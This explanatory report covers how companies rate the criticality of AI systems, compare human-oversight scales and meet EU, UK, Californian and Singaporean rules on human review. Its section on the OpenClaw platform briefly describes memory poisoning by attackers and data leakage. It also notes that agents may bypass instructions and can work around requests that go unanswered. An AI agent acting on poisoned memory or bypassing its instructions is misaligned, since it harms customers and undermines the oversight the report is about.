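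A company can also become more dependent on an AI by retiring the system it replaced. Dayos, whose agent receives every internal IT request, fully retired its old ticketing software in 45 days, saving $121,000 a year in licences. It had scored each type of request on how severe an error would be, whether the company could undo the action and whether a person could realistically review it. Those criteria work well for mistakes, but they don't cover an outage. If the agent went down, employees would need another way to report faults, including those that only an engineer may fix.

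Other teams can make the company more dependent on a system without telling the project owner. For example, someone at the retailer might start using the planned routes to text customers their delivery times, and a late route plan would then mean hundreds of wrong messages. The company should repeat the hour, day and week test when staff leave, volumes rise or another team starts using the system's output. Most of the banks MAS reviewed had a process for checking that their ratings were still appropriate.

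### What a critical rating should trigger

MAS's 2025 draft would have required contingency plans for high-risk AI, as Baker McKenzie noted. For a mission-critical project, the plan should include a fallback that staff have tested with the AI switched off. The retailer could run this test at one depot for a day and count how many deliveries the planners complete. The test would also reveal practical problems, such as an order list that staff can open only through the AI system. A busy day is a better test than a quiet one, though the retailer may want to start on a quiet day.

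A fallback can combine fixed rules with human work. Nobody could check every online order for fraud by hand, but the retailer could accept small orders from existing customers under a fixed rule and hold the rest for a phone call. If staff can switch to this rule within 30 minutes, the retailer stays inside its two-hour limit. It will lose some sales and let through some fraud, and it should estimate both beforehand.

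A senior manager who is responsible for the activity should approve the project. For route planning, that might be the chief operating officer. The approver needs to see the tolerable interruption, the tested recovery time and the capacity of the fallback, because "we have a manual process" could describe either the six planners the company had at launch or the three who remain.

The company should then introduce the system in stages. IMDA recommends rolling out agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, since a company cannot anticipate every risk. If the retailer starts with a depot that handles 60 deliveries a day and the system fails completely there, undelivered orders would take 15 days to fill the warehouse. Planners at the other depots would still be working by hand, so the retailer could send some of them to help. It should keep the old planning software until the fallback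 has passed a test at full volume.

Somebody must also be able to stop the system without causing further damage. ASIFMA told MAS that a "kill switch", which disables a system immediately, may not be feasible for some designs, and asked when other controls would be enough. Its examples included limiting how fast the system can act, redirecting work to a fallback and disabling only part of the system. For the route planner, redirecting the work makes more sense than shutting the system down. An agent that pays suppliers may need an immediate stop, but the company also has to know which payments were half finished.

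Employees need to practise stopping a system, because improvised repairs can make a failure worse. In August 2012 a faulty software deployment caused the US trading firm Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and about 45 minutes of trading cost the firm more than $460 million. The software was conventional automation rather than AI, but the problem of stopping it was the same. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that staff trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which caused more unintended orders. Knight had no written procedures for such an incident.

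### Keeping unsuitable tools out of critical work

Some tools are not ready for critical work, even with a good fallback. In May 2026, IMDA advised organisations to avoid deploying an unmodified version of the agent platform OpenClaw in mission-critical environments. People instruct its agents through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack. IMDA drew on experiments with the platform by Singapore's government technology and cyber security agencies and by companies including Grab and Microsoft.

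OpenClaw launched with limited security controls, and IMDA's concerns include weak checks on who can use it and what it can access. Third-party add-ons may be unsafe, and an attacker could affect the agent's later work by planting false information in its memory. A manual fallback would help if such an agent stopped working, but it could not recover customer data that the agent had already leaked.

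The advice applies to the platform in its original configuration. IMDA says an organisation can make it safer by tightening the permissive default settings, giving the agent its own login and dividing the work among several agents with narrow roles. Before launch, staff should try actions the agent is supposed to refuse, to confirm the restrictions work. Even then, IMDA advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods.

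IMDA counts systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions as mission-critical environments, which is broader than the test based on interruptions. The retailer's refund agent fits this description because it makes payments, even though the retailer could manage without it for a week. A company that follows the advice should therefore apply it to any agent that can reach sensitive data or money, even if the project has a low rating in the business impact analysis.

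## The range of arrangements from full human control to none

Once a company knows how critical a project is, it can choose how people will supervise the system. Staff can act on a label like "human-in-the-loop" in the project's file only if they know what the person does, what the system may do without approval, and what happens if nobody responds.

Companies can easily forget to decide what happens if nobody responds to a request for approval. Suppose the retailer's refund agent asks a supervisor, who has already gone home, to approve a $900 refund at six on a Friday evening. The agent could hold the payment until Monday, pass the request to a deputy, or pay if nobody objects within four hours. In the last case nobody has approved the refund, though the retailer might describe any of the three arrangements as human approval.

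### Singapore's three positions

PDPC divides the range into three positions. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the AI only makes recommendations, and no decision takes effect until a person actively approves it. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision. The AI has to give the doctor enough information to judge its suggestions, such as the factors it used and the weight of each. If the person doesn't respond, nothing happens, which is safe for a refund but could harm a patient who needs urgent treatment.

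In a human-over-the-loop arrangement (also called human-on-the-loop), the system acts by itself while a person monitors it, and it keeps running if the person stops watching. The person can adjust its settings as it runs and take over if something unexpected happens, such as a model failure.

PDPC's example is satellite navigation, where the software plans a route and the driver can change the settings mid-journey because of congestion. The example is awkward because the driver picks the route and steers the car, so the software never acts by itself. An AI agent that issues refunds all day while a supervisor watches the approval rate and can pause the agent would fit the definition better.

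In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, the system has full control. It acts without waiting for a human response, and nobody can override its decisions. PDPC's examples are a shop's product recommendations and airline software that arranges flights using a model's forecasts of demand and disruption.

When an online shop automates its product recommendations, customers still decide whether to buy, but no employee reviews each recommendation. The shop also keeps some responsibility for the arrangement. In PDPC's worked example, an online food retailer runs its recommendations without human intervention but regularly reviews whether that is still appropriate.

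### Older scales from engineering

Engineers had a finer scale decades earlier. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, listed ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything without the computer's help, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a version of the list in 2000, in which the middle levels differ mainly in what happens when the person stays silent:

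- At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out.
- At level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person.

The refund agent receives about 50 of the harder requests a day and would approve about 40 of them, at an average of $80. Suppose its supervisors don't work at weekends. At level 5, the customers wait until Monday. At level 6, where supervisors have four hours to object, the agent pays out about $6,400 over the weekend without anyone reviewing the refunds. A veto period can make sense where delay does more harm than an occasional mistake, but a company shouldn't describe it as approval.

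Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also argued that a single level of automation is too crude to describe a whole task. They divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

IMDA describes a system at Bank of Singapore that fits this division, automating much of the gathering and analysis but leaving the final decision to people. The bank's staff have to document how a client acquired their wealth. AI agents read the client's tax submissions, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo. The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot approve anything. People check the agents' assessment of the documents and later validate the memo.

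"Human-in-the-loop" would be an accurate label for this system, but it wouldn't show how much the reviewer relies on the agents' reading. If an agent overlooked a property sale, the memo might still look complete. Staff have a chance to find the omission before it reaches the memo when they check the documents.

### Five roles for an agent's user

An AI agent may take dozens of steps for one request, and few companies would want a person to oversee every step in the same way. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. Their example is a user who wants a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model and tools at every level because the essay treats autonomy as a design choice separate from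 ability. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

As an operator, the user plans the work and asks the agent for help. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code. It carries out work only when the user requests or approves it, so the task stops if the user stops working.

A user acting as a collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. For example, the agent summarises reports while the user analyses data. The user can see the agent's progress and take over its tasks at any time. If the user stops responding, the agent can continue with its own tasks, but the user's tasks remain undone.

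When the user is a consultant, the agent leads. It asks the user which areas to explore and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to edit the work directly or take control. Feng and colleagues leave open when the agent should consult the user, and they set no general rule for what it should do if the user doesn't answer. A company would have to specify whether the agent waits or continues with its best guess.

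A user acting as an approver deals with the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential, and can specify beforehand which actions need approval. Some unanswered requests stop the agent, but it can work around others. In the example, the agent asks for a key to an analysis tool and, if it doesn't get one, changes the analysis to avoid the tool. It does wait for the user to confirm the format before it compiles the report.

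As an observer, the user can read the agent's activity logs and shut it down with an emergency off-switch, but cannot give it instructions. If nobody responds, the agent carries on. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such an agent may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think one may be justified where it works in a closed environment, or where evidence shows that human intervention makes the result worse.

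Feng and colleagues place the "approver" role at the second-highest level of agent autonomy. An approver might see two actions out of a hundred, so the word can mislead readers who take it to mean human-in-the-loop, where a person approves every decision. The agent also has to recognise which actions need approval, and they warn that this may be difficult to do reliably. Requiring approval does not necessarily make an agent much safer either. They argue that if a user can let an agent earn money with one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of an agent that earns money without asking.

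Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so an agent could have an approver at every important step without involving a person. A company that borrows these roles for its policy should state that a person must hold them.

### Singapore's four steps and the UK's spectrum

IMDA draws on the Knight essay for its own scale, which has four steps:

- When the agent proposes and the human operates, a person reviews and approves every action.
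- When they collaborate, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- When the agent operates and the human approves, it stops only for critical steps or failures. Examples are deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.
- When the agent operates and the human observes, it needs no approval, though the company may audit its actions afterwards.

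The boundary between the two middle steps depends on what the company counts as "significant" or "critical". If the refund agent needs approval for every payment, it is collaborating. If it needs approval only above $200, it pays the average $80 refund without asking, and the supervisor has become an approver. Changing one number in the settings can move a project along the scale, so the company should decide who may change that number.

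*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examines how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. It adopts all five Knight roles and calls them an "autonomy spectrum". A customer who asks AI to explain an account's features is an operator, while one who signs off a transfer that the AI has prepared is an approver. Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous and does not predict that every use will move along the whole spectrum.

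The review is not quite consistent about the roles. In its executive summary, the AI recommends and the consultant decides. In a later chart, the AI leads and the consultant gives guidance, which is closer to the Knight essay. An unanswered question stops the work if the person has to decide, but the AI may be free to continue if the person only gives guidance.

Mills also gives observers more power. He expects a firm's observers to step in when a system moves outside agreed limits, whereas an observer in the Knight essay can only shut the agent down. A supervisor who has only an off-switch and notices one bad refund must either allow it or stop all refunds.

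The table groups the positions by what the person does. The matches are approximate.

| What the person does | If nobody responds | PDPC | Feng and colleagues | IMDA | Mills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything, with help from the AI | Nothing takes effect | Human-in-the-loop | Operator | Agent proposes, human operates | Operator |
| Shares the work and can take over | The agent continues until it reaches a step that needs the person | No close match | Collaborator | Agent and human collaborate | Collaborator |
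| Guides an AI that leads the work | Depends on the design | No close match | Consultant | No close match | Consultant |
| Approves only certain actions | Those actions should wait while other work continues | Human-in-the-loop for those actions only | Approver | Agent operates, human approves | Approver |
| Monitors the system and can step in | The system carries on | Human-over-the-loop | No close match | No close match | Observer |
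| Reads the logs but cannot change a single decision | The system carries on | Human-out-of-the-loop | Observer | Agent operates, human observes | No close match |

On the ten-level engineering scale, human-in-the-loop oversight covers levels 1 to 5. The veto period at level 6 is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight. At level 7 and above, the person learns about an action only after the computer has taken it, if at all.

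### Conflicting uses of "human-in-command"

Some organisations use the same label for very different arrangements. At a conference in London on 16 September 2026, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey described "human in command" as an arrangement in which a person keeps the final say throughout. He gave the example of agents that negotiate contracts, which can prepare the work but cannot take a binding action until a person approves it, according to Mondaq.

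AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* uses "human-in-command" to mean shaping how an organisation uses and evaluates its systems over time, with a focus on overall goals and effects on society. The European Commission's expert group on AI had used the term similarly in its 2019 ethics guidelines, to mean the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its wider economic and social effects, and to decide when and how to use the system.

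Under Shah's definition, an agent cannot make any contracts by itself, but under the broader definition it could make hundreds, with the board considering once a year whether it should be doing so.

The meaning of "in the loop" varies too. Shah used it for a person who takes part in the decision and can redirect the agent while it works. PDPC and AI Forum New Zealand use it only when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. Suppose a supervisor watches the refund agent and corrects it as it works, but the agent pays customers without waiting for approval. Shah could call that human-in-the-loop, but PDPC would call it human-over-the-loop.

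Different interpretations of an oversight term can cause trouble when a company buys an AI system. If a supplier promises "human-in-command" oversight, the customer might expect a person to approve every payment, while the supplier intends to hold a quarterly review. Both could sign the contract in good faith and discover the difference only after a bad payment.

A company's policy should therefore define each label it uses, and the project's file should describe the arrangement in full. For the refund agent, the retailer could write: "The agent pays refunds of up to $200 without asking. It holds larger refunds until the duty supervisor approves them. If the supervisor has not answered within four working hours, the request goes to the deputy. If neither answers, the agent does not pay the refund."

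The law firm TLT gives UK financial firms similar advice in *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. It warns that saying a person remains "in the loop" will not be enough. Firms need to be clear about what they expect the person to do, what information the person receives and when the person can intervene. TLT also wants them to document how they record challenges and how escalation works.

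### Autonomy and scope of action

A system's position on any of these scales describes how freely it works, but indicates little about how much damage it could do. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy, which is how far the agent can decide for itself how to reach a goal. Autonomy depends mainly on the agent's instructions and how closely people are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one that uses its own judgement, even if nobody approves the steps of either.

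An agent's action-space is the set of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. One agent might work only in a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect other systems. Another might have access to the company's internal databases or outside services. An agent may be able only to read information in a given system, or also to change it.

IMDA illustrates the difference with an agent that helps software engineers:

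| | Narrow scope of action | Wide scope of action |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one | Browses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose faults, but cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes and tests code, and releases it without asking |

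A scale that measured only human involvement would rank an agent that only reads files the same as one that releases code, if neither has to ask anyone before acting. But the agent that releases code could take the product offline for every customer, while the one that reads files may misdiagnose a fault but cannot break the product.

Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction between autonomy and what they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

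For the retailer, scope could matter more than the approval threshold. If the refund agent can pay only the card the customer used, and no more than the price of the order, a wrong refund costs the retailer at most the price of one appliance. If the agent logs in through an account that can pay any amount to any bank account, a single error or successful fraud could cost far more, even if the supervisor's role is the same.

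The retailer should enforce the limit through the agent's permissions, since an agent may bypass an instruction. IMDA also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people should not be able to give an agent permissions greater than their own. Otherwise, a junior employee could use the agent to open payroll records they are not allowed to see.

The scope of some agents is hard to list. A computer-use agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can do anything a person could do on the same computer. The company can still restrict it by giving it a separate account and a machine that holds no sensitive files.

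People are still needed when an agent's scope is narrow. A limit on payments does not help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. An agent that can only read data may also cause harm if it can access both customer records and an outside service, because it could send the records out. The company has to consider permissions together, since each can look harmless alone.

### How MSD grades its agents

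The pharmaceutical company MSD grades its agents on five levels of agency. According to IMDA, the grade depends on what an agent can do, its permissions, how people oversee it and what data it can use. MSD uses "agency" more broadly than the Knight essay does, because its levels also reflect human oversight.

The level determines how MSD reviews the project. Agents at the lower levels go through a light process, and those in the middle get an AI impact assessment. The specialists who review the design of the company's systems review agents at higher levels, with testing where appropriate. MSD does not consider monitoring enough for the highest levels. It is building software that enforces its policies while an agent runs, and intends to have this in place before it allows those levels of autonomy.

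A combined grade helps send projects to the right reviewers, but it is less useful for deciding what to change. One agent might get a high grade because it can alter many systems, even though a person approves each alteration. Another might get the same grade because it works without approval, even though it can alter only a few systems. MSD could make the first safer by removing permissions, while the second might need an approval point. A company that copies the method should record autonomy and scope separately, alongside the combined grade.

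MSD also limits agents that come with software it buys to acting within the supplier's own product by default. The supplier will have tested its agent there, but may not have tested how it acts on other companies' software. Employees may find it inconvenient that an agent in one program cannot update a record in another, but the limit makes a fault in that agent less likely to spread.

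## What the law requires whatever the company prefers

The law requires a minimum level of human oversight for some projects, however cheap or accurate their AI systems are. Suppose a lender finds that its AI wrongly refuses one applicant in 500, and that paying people to check every refusal would cost more than the errors do. In the EU, the lender can't drop the checks for that reason alone, because data protection law restricts decisions like these when a machine makes them alone. A policy should therefore identify the projects with a legal minimum before anyone weighs costs against risks.

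The rules that apply depend mostly on where the affected people are, what the decision is about, and whether the company works in a regulated industry such as banking. The company's location matters less. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers high-risk systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the company is elsewhere. The table lists the main rules for companies operating in the EU, the UK, California and Singapore. The last two rows list guidance from financial regulators.

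| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What the person must be able to do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name | A high-risk system | Understand, override and stop the system (the provider must make this possible) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
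| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers | A high-risk system | Carry out the oversight, with suitable competence, training, authority and support | Same dates |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Change the decision before it takes effect, or review it afterwards where an exception allows automation | Since 25 May 2018 |
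| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kinds of organisation in the UK | The same kind of decision | Review the decision if the person affected asks | Since 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Mainly larger businesses that handle Californians' data | AI that replaces human decisions on jobs, credit, housing, education or healthcare | Interpret the output, weigh other information and change the decision | By 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such AI |
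| Guidelines of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Financial institutions in Singapore | Any use of AI | Depends on the risk | In phases, from 7 October 2027 and by 7 October 2028 |
| Good practice from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial firms that the FCA regulates | Use of AI in the firm's business | Exercise meaningful oversight, in proportion to the risk | Existing rules already apply |

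### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life insurance. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI in July 2026, but a company that buys a hiring tool now will probably still be using it when those duties start.

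A listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if the system does only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but not if the system profiles people, for example by predicting which applicants will perform well.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

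- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A company does not meet this requirement if the only employee who understands the system needs a sales director's permission to press the stop button.

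A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. A company can also become a provider by using a general-purpose product for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants with an ordinary chatbot.

Neither article requires a person to approve every output, with one main exception. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as facial images, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

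Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to complying with Article 14, based on the country's trial scheme for AI regulation. The guide makes the deployer responsible for choosing how much autonomy the system has and for writing a matching procedure. Whatever the level of autonomy, the company needs a way to deactivate the system immediately and a plan for continuing the work without it. The system should record what it proposed and what the person finally did.

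AESIA also wants companies to assess what staff have learned from their training. One method is a test mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes. In the guide's example, a system proposes an amount of public aid that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official must find and correct the error. The provider should make this mode available only in test environments, so that the deliberate mistakes don't affect real families.

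The guide goes further than Article 14 in one respect: it usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. It advises against relying on people to reverse actions afterwards, because some harm to people's rights is hard to undo. This makes sense for public aid, where a short delay matters less than a wrong refusal. It is less convincing in the guide's other example, where a doctor validates each dose from a smart insulin pump. Some automated pumps already on the market adjust the insulin every few minutes, and no doctor could approve each adjustment.

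Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a company with a very fast system could comply in another way. It should expect to explain to the regulator why it did so.

### Decisions about people under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing an online credit application is a standard example. A company can fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

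A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer who has no real influence on the decision. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule's reach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in people's protection, because the agency would have no duties under Article 22 and the lender usually couldn't explain how the agency had calculated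 the score.

The ruling concerned a score that one company sends to another, but a company that calls its own scoring tool "advisory" should also worry about it. If staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, a regulator or court may conclude that the tool makes the decision. The Court set no percentage for how often staff must depart from a score. A company can measure how often its staff do so, but they may agree often because the score is good, so the company also needs evidence that they looked at the individual cases.

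### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The new provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026).

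Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though it requires companies to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The government can add detail through regulations.

For now, the fullest interpretation is the draft guidance that the ICO published for consultation on 31 March 2026, which will inform a statutory code of practice. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the chapter on the scope of the rules, the person involved should:

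- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision, before the company applies it. Spot checks are not enough because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count either. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. If a human resources manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the involvement is meaningful. In another example, a bank's decisions are solely automated because its system raises customers' credit limits based on a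 profile of their spending, and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains.

Some automatic outcomes fall outside the legal requirements because the system only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. The appliance retailer's program for refunding unopened goods within 30 days probably falls into this group. Its AI agent does not, because it evaluates each customer's description of a fault.

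It is less clear whether refusing a refund is "significant". An $80 refund may matter little to most customers, but losing the price of a washing machine could be serious for someone with little money. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to all the decisions unless the company can confidently tell which customers would be significantly affected.

UK law gives the retailer a choice that EU law often would not. The retailer can have a person review each decision before the customer receives it, or it can automate the decisions and provide four safeguards. It must then tell customers about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

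In the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), "human involvement" means a person's part in making the decision, while "human intervention" is a review that the customer requests afterwards. The reviewer needs authority and training similar to those of the person involved in the original decision, and must also consider any new evidence from the customer. The company must respond within one month, but can take up to two more months for complex or multiple requests.

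Suppose the refund agent would refuse 300 requests a month. At six minutes each, reviewing all the refusals before they were sent would take 30 hours. If one customer in five challenged a refusal, reviewing only the challenges would take six hours, but a customer who was wrongly refused and didn't complain would get nothing. The ICO also advises companies to track how often reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

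A company cannot base a significant decision even partly on some kinds of sensitive information, including health data, without meaningful human involvement, unless the person gives explicit consent or a narrow legal condition applies. The retailer's agent could use health data unintentionally, for example by taking into account a customer's explanation that a hospital stay delayed the return. The retailer could have the agent pass such requests to an employee.

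### How a nominal reviewer fails the test

A Dutch case against Uber shows what happens when a company cannot prove that its employees meaningfully reviewed its software's findings. Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. It said its employees had investigated and made the decisions, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The court therefore treated the decisions as automated under Article 22, even though people had taken part.

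Uber's difficulty was evidence, so a company that relies on human review should collect it as it goes along. The ICO recommends recording how the person was involved. It had already warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The ICO also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system.

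Reviewers also need enough time. If a recruiter has four hours to confirm the rejection of 2,700 job applicants whom an AI tool ranked below the cut-off, that leaves just over five seconds for each person. The recruiter may have the authority and training to change any rejection, but cannot read the applications in that time, so the review fails the ICO's test. At five minutes per applicant, the review would take 225 hours.

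Relying on a nominal reviewer can leave a company in a worse legal position than openly automating the decision. A UK employer that believes its recruiter makes the decisions has no obvious reason to set up the four safeguards. If the recruiter's involvement turns out not to be meaningful, the employer has been making automated decisions without those safeguards.

This seems to be common in recruitment. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded employers would need more safeguards than its evidence suggested they had. The sample is too small to estimate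 how common the problem is across the country, but it shows that some companies make this mistake.

### California

California's privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending and employment. A business stays outside these rules if a person who knows how to interpret the output analyses it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

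These conditions are close to the ICO's, and the recruiter with five seconds for each applicant probably wouldn't meet them either. A business that does use the technology for a significant decision must tell people beforehand and, in most cases, let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

In September 2026 California also adopted a law against letting AI alone make firing decisions. An employer there should treat human review of dismissals as a legal matter, even if its software is only meant to flag poor performance.

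### What financial regulators expect

The guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 apply to all financial institutions in Singapore and to every form of AI. MAS can take poor compliance into account when it assesses an institution's risk, although breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself.

The Business Times lists human oversight as one of the life-cycle controls. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* places these controls in the second phase, in October 2028.

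The November 2025 draft was more specific about how reviewers can fail. According to Mondaq, it said that human oversight should take account of automation bias and decision fatigue, and that institutions should document interventions. MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need, so a bank that writes detailed rules for agents now will probably have to revise them.

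The UK's FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice, on 19 October 2026. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the collection creates no new regulatory expectations because the FCA is applying rules that firms already have to follow. These include the Consumer Duty, which makes firms responsible for their customers' outcomes. The FCA expects firms to maintain meaningful human oversight and not treat it as "a box-ticking exercise", in the words of National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

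National Law Review describes some firms that introduced AI tools before setting up governance for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. The FCA also expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

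The FCA's publication on good and poor practice covers AI that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another product, including tools that staff use to support their own decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). A UK lender that has a person decide every loan may avoid the data protection rules on automated decisions, but it still has to meet the FCA's expectations for the AI tool that person uses.

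### A person in each decision, or the ability to intervene

Most of these rules expect the person who oversees a system to have the competence to understand its output, enough information to judge it and the authority to change it. Reviewers also need enough time, though the rules seldom say so directly. A reviewer can't consider the relevant data in five seconds, as the ICO requires them to do, and a deployer that gives its reviewers no time would struggle to show that it gives them the support Article 26 requires.

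The rules differ on when a person has to act. For most high-risk systems, the AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, so a supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough. Under the GDPR, a company needs a person involved in each significant decision unless an exception applies. In the UK and California, the rules also depend on whether a person is involved in each decision, but a company can usually proceed without one if it provides the required safeguards.

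One project can fall under several rules, and meeting one doesn't mean meeting the others. Suppose a lender in the EU uses AI to refuse loans, and a supervisor watches the refusal rate and can reverse any decision or stop the system. From December 2027, that arrangement might satisfy the AI Act's oversight requirement. But no person would be meaningfully involved in each refusal, so the lender would also need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR and someone to handle challenges.

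If the lender has neither, it must involve a person in every refusal, whatever the cost. It can still decide how to organise the work, for instance by using the AI to gather documents so that the reviewer has more time for the decision.

A company that operates in several countries could apply the strictest rule everywhere, which is simpler to explain to staff but may require thousands of reviews that local law does not. If it varied its rules by country instead, it would need to know which country's rules protect each person and to watch for changes such as the ICO's final guidance. The single strict rule will often be cheaper for a small company that makes few significant decisions.

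## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

A reviewer can have the authority, training and information that the law requires and still miss most of a system's mistakes. None of the legal tests of human involvement sets a minimum catch rate, which is the share of mistakes that reviewers detect and correct. If the retailer's refund agent makes 30 mistakes in a month and its supervisors catch 18, the catch rate is 60% and the other 12 mistakes go through.

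### The argument that oversight gives false assurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, and others stress that staff are free to overrule it. Seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all these policies depend on people being able to find and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that the vast majority of research suggests people can't do this reliably.

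If he is right, requiring oversight can make matters worse. Officials feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm because a reviewer will check it. When the algorithm harms someone, the reviewer, who had little power, takes the blame instead of the leaders who chose the algorithm.

Green gives examples of people trusting algorithms too much and of people wrongly overriding them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often departed from the advice of algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but this usually made their decisions worse. They detained many people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

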